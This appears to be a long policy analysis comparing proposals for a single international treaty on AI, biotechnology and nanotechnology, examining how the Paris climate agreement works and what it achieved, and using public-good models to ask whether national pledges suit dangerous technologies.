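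The species treaty is an easy case for mandatory precaution, though, because it is fairly clear which choice protects the species, whereas the safer choice in dual-use research is often unclear. The scientists who altered the bird flu virus argued that their work was a precaution because it would help them develop a remedy. R Street, a US think tank that opposes a worldwide AI regulator, warns that addressing one existential risk can create another, including war. Wilson partly answers this by requiring only precautions of modest cost when a risk is unknowable, but the experts would still have to estimate the value of research that nobody had been allowed to do.

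Some lawyers think states already have a duty of this kind. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate the existential risk from AI. Even if that is right, the principle has twenty definitions, so governments can't determine from it which measures would satisfy the duty. Mandatory precaution is easiest to defend for a short list of experiments that could cause a global disaster and whose benefits can wait. It would be much harder to apply to AI or nanotechnology as a whole.

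### Principles, coordinators and a convention on extinction

Three other proposals are less detailed. One, published in 2024, supplied the three-feature definition of convergence given earlier. It argues that regulators test nanomaterials for toxicity but pay too little attention to how the particles clump together or interact with radiation over time, and that they check brain implants for infection and bleeding but not for effects on a patient's sense of identity.

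The proposal contains ten principles. Some are specific: nanoparticles in the body should break down within a reasonable time, and the law should punish hacking a person's implant at least as severely as hacking critical infrastructure. Others concern mental privacy, vulnerable groups and public participation. Lawyers and courts could apply many of them by interpreting existing law more broadly, without waiting for a treaty. The tenth principle concerns who should carry out the reforms. According to the proposal, no existing institution is well placed to do it, and a new organisation for converging technologies should be considered. The principles are strongest on devices in or near the body and much less useful for AI models that speed up biological research.

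Metzl's proposal in *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance* covers more than technology. He compares separate treaties on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons to developing a new vaccine for every strain of flu, when a universal vaccine would target what all the strains have in common. In his view, the common element in these problems is the failure of states to act together. Each country would appoint one coordinator for all shared global challenges, including AI, synthetic biology and climate change. A new body under the United Nations would bring the coordinators together, run exercises to prepare for crises, and grade every country each year on its governance and preparedness.

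Annual grades would cost little and could embarrass governments that care about their reputation, but they would have less effect on governments that profit from weak rules. The country that hosts the embryo-editing clinic, for example, could accept a poor grade and keep the business.

The Regulatory Institute has drafted a Convention on Existential Risks, which would apply to any threat to human survival, whatever its source. In *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute's founder, Kohler (2020), argued for international preparation by imagining a virus that killed everyone it infected. The institute argues that governments might give up more sovereignty to prevent extinction than they would for ordinary risks. It also wants surveillance of the oceans to address a risk that the other proposals overlook. Gene editing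 with CRISPR doesn't need a large facility, so someone could do it on a ship registered in a weak state or on a platform in international waters. The text is a preliminary draft, and the institute has asked others to lobby for it because it can't do so itself.

| Proposal | What it covers | Legal form | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott's FASTIR (2011) | Emerging technologies, including future ones | Binding framework with few duties; protocols later | Shared information; networks of regulators and companies |
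| Wilson's treaty (2013) | Technologies that could cause a global catastrophe | Binding, with detailed duties | Experts who can restrict or ban |
| Ten principles (2024) | Converging technologies, especially in the body | Mostly existing law, more broadly interpreted | Courts, rights and public participation |
| Metzl's UN body (2024) | Shared global challenges, including climate and nuclear weapons | New body under the United Nations | National coordinators and yearly grades |
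| Regulatory Institute's draft convention | Any threat to human survival | Binding convention | Common measures for all such risks, including surveillance at sea |

### The argument for a single agreement

The argument behind these proposals has four premises, and Wilson comes closest to stating them all. First, technologies are merging, so rules for separate fields won't cover what happens between them. Second, some future risks are unknown, and states that wait for them to appear will negotiate too late. Third, the fields need similar institutions, which states shouldn't have to build several times. Fourth, dangerous work will move to where the rules are weakest, so the rules have to apply everywhere. Each premise is at least partly true, but each has a problem that weakens the case for a single agreement.

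Wilson's examples of merging technologies don't show much need for a new treaty. One is a film that combines a plant protein with nanomaterials to turn sunlight into electricity. Ordinary product regulators could probably handle it. Another is a weapon that releases an engineered organism when it detects certain genetic traits in a person. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such a weapon. The use of AI to speed up biology is better evidence that a new treaty is needed.

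An agency that covered every combination would also have to judge gene editors, brain implants, nanoparticles and AI models, and only a few of its members would fully understand any one case. However, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that separate organisations each have to hire their own machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. That is a good reason to create a shared pool of AI specialists whom the biological bodies could consult, but it doesn't require one board to decide everything.

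Unknown risks are a good reason to prepare in advance, but talks that cover more subjects are likely to take longer. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. They also cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Talks on AI alone would be difficult, since more than eighty countries are pursuing AI strategies based on different regulatory philosophies, according to *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026). Wilson and Baum also warn of "treaty fatigue", because some developing countries lack the resources to administer more agreements.

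FASTIR would avoid much of this delay by leaving the difficult questions to protocols, but states would still have to negotiate a protocol if a new danger appeared. Wilson's experts could act at once, but states would hesitate much longer before giving them that power. A single agreement seems unlikely to be both quick to conclude and able to respond immediately to new dangers.

The premise about shared institutions has the best historical support. The Montreal Protocol, meant to protect the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace the worst chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. States took decades to correct the mistake. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show how separate treaties can work against each other. Something similar could happen if an AI body promoted open models while a biotechnology body tried to keep dangerous designs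 private. Separate bodies also duplicate staff and meetings, which is hardest on poor countries and small civil society groups.

But technologies with similar institutions may still need different rules, because different harms need different remedies. Toxic nanoparticles call for laboratory tests and exposure limits, while heritable genome editing raises ethical questions that tests can't settle. Abbott and Metzl, two of the strongest advocates of common institutions, don't argue for common rules. Abbott accepts that where the main concern is a clash with ethical traditions, an international body should perhaps only help countries exchange information and views. Metzl, who wants one body for nearly every global problem, criticizes the present patchwork but says this doesn't mean there "can or even should be one universal system" for engineered biology. He wants each country to have the best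 regulation that fits its own values.

One institution would also be an easier target for lobbyists. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that a system of many bodies favors powerful states and companies, which can afford to attend every meeting.

Wilson illustrates the problem of havens with Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. With a virus that could spread worldwide, a single unregulated country might be enough to put every other country at risk. But a broad agreement gives each government more reasons to stay out. A state that would accept laboratory safety rules might refuse limits on its AI companies, and if the two were combined, the world would get neither. A dispute over one technology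 could also delay decisions on the rest. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between wide participation and strict rules, and think a central body is unlikely to achieve both.

Separate protocols would prevent a dispute over one technology from blocking agreement on the others, since states could sign the biological protocol and leave AI for later. But any state could also decline a protocol and become a haven for the work it restricts. A single package would make it easier to trade concessions across subjects than it is when separate bodies handle each one. For example, a country that disliked inspections might accept them in return for access to AI or medical technology.

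### Many institutions instead of one

The main alternative is a regime complex of overlapping institutions, like the one that already covers bioengineering. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI governance to develop this way and sees three advantages. Different bodies can work at the same time on scientific assessment, access to technology and military uses. Membership can vary, with nearly every state in one forum and a small group of willing or capable states in another. And governments can begin with declarations and shared norms while a treaty is still out of reach. (AI-only framework conventions, which Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine, would be one possible part of such a system.)

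The Carnegie Endowment paper also describes two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, the institutions can leave gaps, duplicate one another's work and make it hard to hold governments to account. Rival powers can use whichever forum suits them, or create new ones to weaken the old. China and its partners later gave dissatisfied states another forum when they founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026.

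Climate governance is itself a regime complex. The Carnegie Endowment paper lists the climate convention alongside the Montreal Protocol, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and a coalition of cities. Citing Paris as a precedent for putting everything under one agreement therefore leaves out much of the system around it.

Separate institutions sometimes combine over time. Cihon and colleagues describe how a general tariff agreement and many smaller trade deals merged into the World Trade Organization, but this took decades, including many years of inaction. The organization became powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Supporters of a strong central body hope for this kind of influence, but it is also a reason to be careful about which body gets the power.

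Cihon and colleagues, who consider only AI, conclude that a well-designed central institution could help if it covered "a set of coherent issues", but that a badly designed one that states couldn't easily change might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. The biodiversity convention's study of AI in synthetic biology and the Paris Call's attention to biological misuse are small signs of coordination.

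Their condition about coherent issues becomes harder to meet as states add technologies. AI and biology probably meet it, because the same evidence about a model can matter to both regulators. The case for including nanotechnology and neurotechnology is weaker. States could include these two in a shared secretariat, reporting system or pool of AI specialists, as Abbott's framework would allow, and wait to write protocols for them until someone identifies a risk that existing regulators can't handle.

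## How the Paris Agreement works and what it has achieved

The Paris Agreement was the second attempt to add national emission targets to the 1992 climate convention. In the first, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments negotiated one another's targets and agreed on penalties for missing them. Under Paris, each government writes its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

### Why Kyoto's targets gave way to pledges

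Kyoto's targets were legally binding and applied mainly to developed countries. The penalties for missing them looked severe. The OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* describes how a country that missed its 2008–2012 target had to make up the shortfall plus another 30% in the next period, and could not take part in emissions trading until it did.

Governments could avoid all of this by not joining or by leaving. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998, but the Senate was hostile and his successor rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target, and announced its withdrawal in 2011 before any penalty could apply. Even a country that stayed could soften its penalty, because the penalty would apply in a later period, for which the country still had to negotiate its target.

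The protocol also set no targets for developing countries, including China, which had become the largest emitter by the time the first period began. The United States would not accept binding cuts unless they also applied to China, and China would not accept cuts imposed by others. Both could sign the Paris Agreement because it let each country set its own target.

### One five-year cycle

The *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC), has 29 articles, a handful of which set out a cycle that repeats every five years. Article 2 sets the common aim of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. No article divides the necessary cuts among countries.

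The cycle starts with the nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan and target that each party sets for itself. Under Article 4, every party must submit one every five years, and the secretariat keeps them in a public registry. Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". A party can also revise its NDC between rounds to strengthen it.

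The current round of NDCs, which contain targets for 2035, was due in 2025, but most governments were late. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* reported that only 60 parties, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted theirs in time for the UN's 2025 assessment. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had done so, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for that month's climate conference.

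Under Article 13, each party must then publish an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress towards its NDC. The parties later agreed to do this every two years, and the next reports are due on 31 December 2026. A team of experts reviews each report and suggests improvements. After the review, the government takes part in a session where the parties consider its progress.

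The review must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and must respect national sovereignty. Under the detailed rules the parties adopted in 2018, the experts may not judge whether an NDC is adequate. A country with a trivial target can therefore do very well in the review if its records are excellent.

Every five years, the parties also assess their collective progress in a global stocktake under Article 14. The first took place in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. The stocktake doesn't grade individual countries. Its result is supposed to inform the next NDCs, due around 2030, but each government decides how to respond. In the first stocktake, governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels. Three years later, hardly any of the trends covered by the stocktake's goals were on track, apart from a few in renewable energy, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributes to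 the UN's annual assessment.

Two other articles support the cycle. Article 9 requires developed countries to provide money to developing ones for cutting emissions and adapting to a hotter climate, but it gives no amount, which is set instead by separate political goals. Developed countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and the UNFCCC draft records that they passed that level in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The promise was therefore met two years late, and developing countries have complained about finance at nearly every conference since.

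Article 15 creates a compliance committee of experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report. It can then talk to the government, help it find assistance, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the document is missing. It cannot fine anyone, and it cannot open a case on its own initiative because a party missed its emissions target.

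### What the law requires

The Paris Agreement is a treaty and binds its parties, but most of its binding duties concern procedure.

| Part of the agreement | What a party must do | What the text leaves to the government |
|---|---|---|
| NDC (Article 4) | Submit one every five years and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it | The size and type of target; actually reaching it |
| Reporting (Article 13) | Report emissions and progress; take part in the review | Whether to follow the experts' suggestions |
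| Global stocktake (Article 14) | Assess collective progress together with the other parties | How to change its own plans in response |
| Finance (Article 9) | Provide money and report on it, if it is a developed country | How much to give |

Whether a provision is legally binding often depends on one verb. Parties "shall" submit NDCs, but developed countries "should" adopt economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts. The last draft in Paris used "shall" for those targets too. American negotiators insisted on "should" because President Obama intended to join without asking the Senate, and a legally binding target would have made that very hard to defend.

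In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held unanimously that Article 4 limits a party's discretion over the content of its NDC. Many governments read the article as giving them almost complete freedom. The court set out its view in an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. A government must do its utmost to put forward an NDC that reflects its highest possible ambition, and the parties' NDCs, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments must also take measures capable of achieving what they have pledged. This is a duty to make a serious effort, so a government that tries hard and misses its target has not necessarily broken it.

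The court also found that customary international law requires all states, including those outside the climate treaties, to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaks these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct, and to pay compensation if the injured state can show a sufficient causal link.

An advisory opinion isn't binding, although national judges can rely on it and some probably will. The harder problem is applying it to individual countries, because the court gave no formula for dividing the remaining effort among them. The current NDCs clearly fail the court's collective test, since they would lead to far more than 1.5°C of warming, but a government can accept the opinion and still argue that other countries are responsible for the shortfall.

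### The United States joins and leaves

Under Article 21, the agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55% of global emissions had joined. The emissions threshold meant that small emitters couldn't bring it into force by themselves. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than a year after its adoption.

Under Article 28, a party can't give notice of withdrawal until it has been a member for three years, and its exit takes effect a year after the notice. These delays kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of President Trump's first term. 21st Century Chronicle reports that the first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020 and that President Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021.

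By Trump's second term, the three-year bar on withdrawal had expired, so the United States only had to give a year's notice. It did so on 27 January 2025, and its membership ended on 27 January 2026, according to the UN's official notification, *United States of America* (2025).

This time the government also decided to leave the parent treaty, the 1992 convention. Its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second notification, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026). Until then the United States could still attend meetings under the Paris Agreement as an observer. It officially stayed away from the November 2026 conference in Turkey, but *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers, governors and former officials packed the venues and promised that their country would return "with humility".

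Returning will take an extra step after February 2027, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe American law on leaving and rejoining the convention as a grey zone. According to Just Security, the mainstream view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty the Senate approved if international law allows it. NRDC's *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements* cites the law professor Jean Galbraith, who concluded that a later president could rejoin without a second Senate vote. No president has tried this with the climate convention, and an opponent could well sue.

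The United States is the world's second-largest emitter and the largest historically, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, so its absence matters, though the direct effect on projected warming is modest. A statistical study led by Adrian Raftery, summarised in the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025), estimated the effect if every other country met its goals and the United States made no further cuts. Projected warming would rise by 0.1°C, and the chance of staying below 2°C would fall from 34% to 27%. The study did not account for the possibility that American emissions per dollar would start to rise, or that other governments would follow the American example. WRI, an environmental research institute, found in its review of the agreement's first ten years that no other country had left.

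### Emissions and projected warming

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The figure comes from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) October 2026 report, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers in detail. This was slightly less than in 2024, but the difference was tiny compared with the uncertainty of about 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction. Fossil fuel emissions rose again, but a fall in land-use emissions offset the rise, partly because there were fewer wildfires than in 2024. That fall could easily reverse.

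The slowdown is clearer over a longer period. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. According to the report's summary, which Desdemona Despair (2026) reposted, 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

*Ten years post-Paris*, by the British think tank ECIU, gives a more favourable comparison, with emissions growing 18.4% in the decade before Paris and only 1.2% since. UNEP's rate of 0.8% a year would add up to about 7% over nine years, so the two organisations can't be counting the same thing. Both found a slowdown, but UNEP's figures don't support a claim that emissions have been almost flat since 2015.

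Projections of warming by the end of the century depend on what modellers assume governments will do. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses national climate policies, published its latest figures in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's pledge figure for 2026, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives its figures for 2025.

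| Assumption | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments continue their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Governments meet their NDC targets | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Governments also meet their net-zero targets | – | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

UNEP used some of the Tracker's data, so the close match between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. In both sets of figures, the projection would fall by only 0.1 or 0.2°C if governments met every NDC target. According to Rogelj, this is partly because many countries still need stronger policies to reach their targets, and those on track have typically chosen targets well above where their emissions were already heading.

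The new NDCs were supposed to correct this. UNEP analysed plans from around two thirds of countries and calculated that, if governments carried them out in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% lower than in 2025. Limiting warming to below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%, and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot, which UNEP now considers unavoidable, would take 45%. Climate Action Tracker found that its projection for the NDC targets did not improve in this round and that overall progress had essentially stalled for five years.

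In UNEP's latest report, the gap between pledges and the 1.5°C path shrank from 25 billion tonnes on the old benchmark to 16 billion on a new, easier one. UNEP had to replace the benchmark because governments had waited too long to meet the original, and Rogelj warns that the smaller gap isn't progress.

### How much credit the agreement deserves

Supporters of the agreement usually argue that projected warming has fallen sharply since 2015. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) puts the earlier projection at about 4°C and the current one at about 2.6°C. The draft decision for the 2026 conference contained nearly the same comparison, but with the qualification that "some projections" before Paris had exceeded 4°C.

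The comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 2.6°C figure depends on governments keeping their promises, while 4°C was roughly where the world was heading without new promises. On current policies, the latest estimates are 2.7 and 2.8°C. Modellers have also changed their methods, which UNEP said explained some of the improvement between its 2024 and 2025 reports. A drop of more than a degree would still be a large achievement, if the agreement caused it.

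Raftery's study of carbon intensity gives the best evidence that something changed after 2015. Carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of economic output, fell by 1.1% a year before the agreement and by 3.1% a year afterwards. At the newer rate, emissions still rise whenever the world economy grows by more than about 3.2% a year, and growth was faster than the researchers had expected. China's emissions rose even though it cut its carbon intensity by 36%.

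The improvement in carbon intensity still lowered the risk of the worst outcomes. The study put the chance of warming of 3°C or more at 26% in 2015 and 9% ten years later, while the chance of staying below 2°C rose from 5% to 17%. Raftery concludes that the agreement "did work in reducing at least carbon intensity". But comparing the years before and after 2015 can't separate the agreement's effect from that of other changes in the same period, such as much cheaper solar power.

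E&E News' *The Paris Agreement at 10* attributes the falling cost of solar panels and batteries overwhelmingly to China. The Chinese government had industrial reasons to support the factories that make them and would probably have done so without a climate treaty. But national targets can create demand, which lowers prices further as manufacturers expand. Technology and the agreement are therefore not entirely separate causes, and dividing the credit between them requires deciding which gets credit for the demand.

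To estimate the Paris Agreement's effect, the OECD asked experts to imagine a world without it. Seventy responses came from government experts in 64 countries and 178 from experts outside government. The government experts' average agreement with the statement that cutting emissions was a national priority rose from about 66% for 2015 to 84% for 2024. They put the figure at between 50% and 60% for a world without Paris. The experts outside government thought the agreement's main contribution in its first decade was to keep climate change from slipping down the international agenda, more than to raise ambition.

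The same experts expected only 12% of the solution to come about without policy intervention. This is a forecast, but it is evidence against the view that cheap technology will be enough on its own. It doesn't show that the other 88% will come from the Paris Agreement, because governments can tax carbon or subsidise wind farms without a treaty. The respondents also work on climate policy, and many help to carry out the agreement, so they may overrate it.

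Other researchers are more cautious. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025), a study of 106 middle-income countries, describes the agreement's effect on emissions as uncertain. It also cites earlier work that found emissions often fall because economies slow down, regardless of what governments have promised.

The agreement probably helped to sustain climate policies in many countries, and those policies reduced emissions, as UNEP also concludes. But none of this research shows how much of the drop in projected warming, from 4°C to 2.6°C, is due to the agreement, so its share is unknown and may well be much smaller than the whole drop.

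### The conference in Antalya

The parties hold their conference (COP) every year, usually alongside the parties to the 1992 convention. In recent years the host has tried to finish with a "cover decision", a political text that sums up what governments have agreed and what they should do next. COP31 in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without one. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Murat Kurum, told the final session that some parties objected to the proposed Antalya Pact and that there was no agreement on it. Because the parties decide by consensus, these objections were enough to block the pact.

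Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give the developing countries' side in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Relying heavily on unnamed sources, they report that many of these countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. But both accounts agree that governments could not repeat in a new text what they had all accepted in the stocktake three years earlier.

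The agreement kept working despite the failure because the duties to submit NDCs and reports come from the treaty itself, not from an annual political text. The parties also adopted several smaller decisions, including one on a mechanism to help workers and communities through the change to clean energy and one on support for countries hit by climate disasters. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a pledge to get 35% of the world's final energy consumption from electricity by 2035.

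Another failure in Antalya may matter more for the cycle. Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs or on the programme meant to speed up emission cuts, and postponed both to the next session. Governments can therefore keep writing NDCs that are hard to compare. Simon Stiell, head of the convention's secretariat, expressed "deep disappointment" and spoke of reforming the process.

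### Slaughter's case for a weak treaty

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, made the best-known argument for this kind of agreement in Project Syndicate in December 2015, within weeks of the Paris Agreement's adoption. She accepted that Paris "falls woefully short" as a traditional treaty. It had no fixed obligations or sanctions, and she compared its compliance committee to a support group. But she argued that these weaknesses were the reason it could succeed.

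One of Slaughter's reasons was that climate change and the technology for dealing with it develop too fast for permanent commitments. Another was that countries differ too much for the same duties to suit them all. She also argued that if governments couldn't sue one another, they would compete to do better, while journalists, scientists and citizens used the published reports to praise the countries doing the most and press the others to do more. Cities, companies and investors could also join in, which a traditional treaty between states makes difficult.

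She was right about participation. Nearly every country joined, rich and poor, and the United States, the largest historical emitter, has left twice without many others following. Kyoto never had comparable coverage. The argument about cities and companies also has some support. According to ECIU, clean energy investment rose from $232 billion in 2013 to $2.2 trillion in 2025, though falling prices would probably have attracted much of that money anyway. American governors also kept attending the conferences after their federal government stopped.

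Her argument about flexibility has proved only half right. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and pledges that are renewed periodically were meant to take advantage of such surprises. Most governments had the chance in 2025 and 2026 to respond with much tougher targets for 2035, but Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under NDC targets stayed at 2.6°C.

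The prediction about competition has been the least accurate. Most governments missed the deadline for their NDCs, and those on track to meet their targets often chose easy ones, which they would not have done if they were trying to outdo one another. Transparency does let anyone look up which governments are late, and groups such as Climate Action Tracker depend on published plans. But the publicity hasn't embarrassed enough governments into doing more, perhaps because voters care more about energy prices than about how their country compares with others.

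Slaughter also wrote that the agreement "is not law". That was an overstatement even in 2015, since the duties to submit and report were binding, and the claim is harder to defend after the court's opinion. If national courts begin to enforce the standard of highest possible ambition, the agreement will depend less on competition and more on the legal pressure she thought it had replaced. Governments might then write more careful NDCs, or less ambitious ones that they are sure to achieve.

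She did notice one drawback of informality. Under American law, Paris was an executive agreement, which Obama could accept without the Senate and a later president could repudiate. She seems to have thought that the need for an explicit repudiation offered some protection. Trump has now repudiated it twice, and each time the only real delay came from the waiting periods in Article 28.

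## Why national pledges suit emissions better than dangerous technologies

The Paris Agreement could survive two American withdrawals partly because one country's emissions cut helps even if other countries don't make cuts. If Denmark emits a million tonnes less carbon dioxide, that is a million tonnes less in the air, even if every other country misses its target. The usual objection to copying the Paris Agreement for dangerous technologies, that one careless laboratory could undo everyone else's caution, holds only if risky work tends to move to the countries with the weakest rules, or if even one disaster would be too many.

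### Sums and minimums

A stable climate is a public good: nobody can shut a country out of it, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. Every government therefore has a reason to free ride, which means sharing the benefit while leaving the costs to others. How serious this is depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the amounts that n states contribute, and X is the amount they all enjoy, then:

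- for an aggregate-effort good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, the sum of all the efforts;
- for a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest effort;
- for a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest effort.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems in much the same way. Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so the rest of the world can succeed without them. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, since the disease survives if one country lets it circulate. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country's missile system would protect everybody.

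Hirshleifer found that free riding does the least harm under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum, and the most under the best-shot rule, although people often assume that weakest-link problems are the hardest. In a weakest-link problem, a state that reduces its effort loses the benefit too, because others can't make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in experiments. But states have to want the benefit about equally and have the means to provide it. If one government cares little about safety, it sets the level for everyone, however much effort the others make.

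### Ten emitters and ten laboratories

Suppose ten countries emit equal amounts, and nine of them halve their emissions while the tenth changes nothing. Total emissions fall by 45%. They would have fallen by 50% if the tenth had joined, so its absence makes the reduction a tenth smaller.

Suppose that each of ten states runs one dangerous programme, such as a laboratory that alters viruses, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If nine of the states then reduce the risk from their programmes to 0.1% each, the joint risk falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.999⁹, or about 6%.

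The nine states have removed most of the danger, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule they would have achieved nothing, because the smallest effort hasn't changed. When the separate risks are small, the joint risk is close to their sum, which here is 5.9%. The risks of independent accidents therefore add up much as emissions do, and partial participation helps with both.

Relocation can weaken national pledges on dangerous technologies. If nine of ten governments adopt strict rules, scientists and companies may prefer to work in the tenth country.

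| What happens to the ten programmes | Joint risk per year |
|---|---|
| All ten stay at 5% | 40% |
| Nine improve to 0.1% and stay where they are | 6% |
| Six improve; three move to the lax state and stay at 5% | 19% |
| Nine move to the lax state and stay at 5% | 40% |
| Nine move to the lax state, where each has a 10% risk | 63% |
| All ten improve to 0.1% | 1% |

If all nine programmes move to the lax state, the strict rules in nine countries will not have made the world safer. The world could be less safe if that state can't supervise so many laboratories.

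Climate policy has the same weakness, which economists call leakage. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes two ways it happens. When only some countries limit emissions, high-emitting factories can shift production to the others. The countries with limits also buy less fossil fuel, which lowers its price and encourages other countries to burn more. If a fifth of the nine countries' cuts reappeared in the tenth, total emissions would fall by 36% instead of 45%, and complete leakage would cancel the cuts.

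It therefore matters how easily each activity can move to another country. A steelworks is expensive to rebuild abroad, while a small biology laboratory is much cheaper to move. A company can send an AI model across a border as a file, though it can't do the same with the data centre used to train it. There is little direct evidence on whether dangerous research moves abroad. Richard Seed only threatened to take his cloning plans to another country. Patients travel for treatments banned at home, but laboratories might not do the same.

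Even if no dangerous work moves to the state that refused to act, a risk of 6% a year may be unacceptable, because it amounts to about a 45% chance of at least one disaster over ten years. The other nine states have done very well if the disaster is a contaminated river, but if it kills ten million people, they have probably only delayed it. Most of the remaining risk comes from the state that refused, and persuading it to act would cut the yearly risk from 6% to 1%, a far larger improvement than the tenth emitter could make by cutting its emissions.

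Under a system like the Paris Agreement, states choose their own pledges, so the state least interested in safety will pledge the least. A weak pledge is tolerable for emissions, but for a catastrophic technology it could leave most of the danger in place.

### Four different problems

Releasing AI models comes close to a true weakest-link problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can keep a copy. If nine companies keep a dangerous model private and the tenth publishes an equally capable one, the caution of the nine does very little to prevent misuse. This applies only to published models. While companies run their models on their own servers, each one that screens its users makes misuse somewhat harder.

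AI also differs from emissions in how many states matter. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI development, and thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter in AI as they do in emissions. In the numerical example, two programmes that each carry a 5% risk have a joint risk of just under 10%, and if only one becomes safe, the risk is still about 5%. An agreement on frontier AI could therefore leave out most of the world, but hardly the United States or China. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, includes nearly every country and can do without a large one for a while. Specialised biological models need less computing power than frontier models, so an agreement on the biological models would need more members.

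Edited rice that stays in its field is mostly a matter for the country that grows it, but an engineered virus that passes between people may pose two problems. The first is preventing an escape, which is like the example of the ten laboratories, in which every state that improves its safety reduces the risk. The second is containing the virus after an escape, which is more like eradicating polio, because the virus can return from any country that fails to control it.

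Heritable genome editing doesn't fit any of the three formulas well. The harm falls mainly on the edited child and its descendants, so if nine countries forbid it and a tenth allows it, children born in the nine are no less safe. A ban that only some countries join therefore works quite well, except when patients travel abroad for the procedure.

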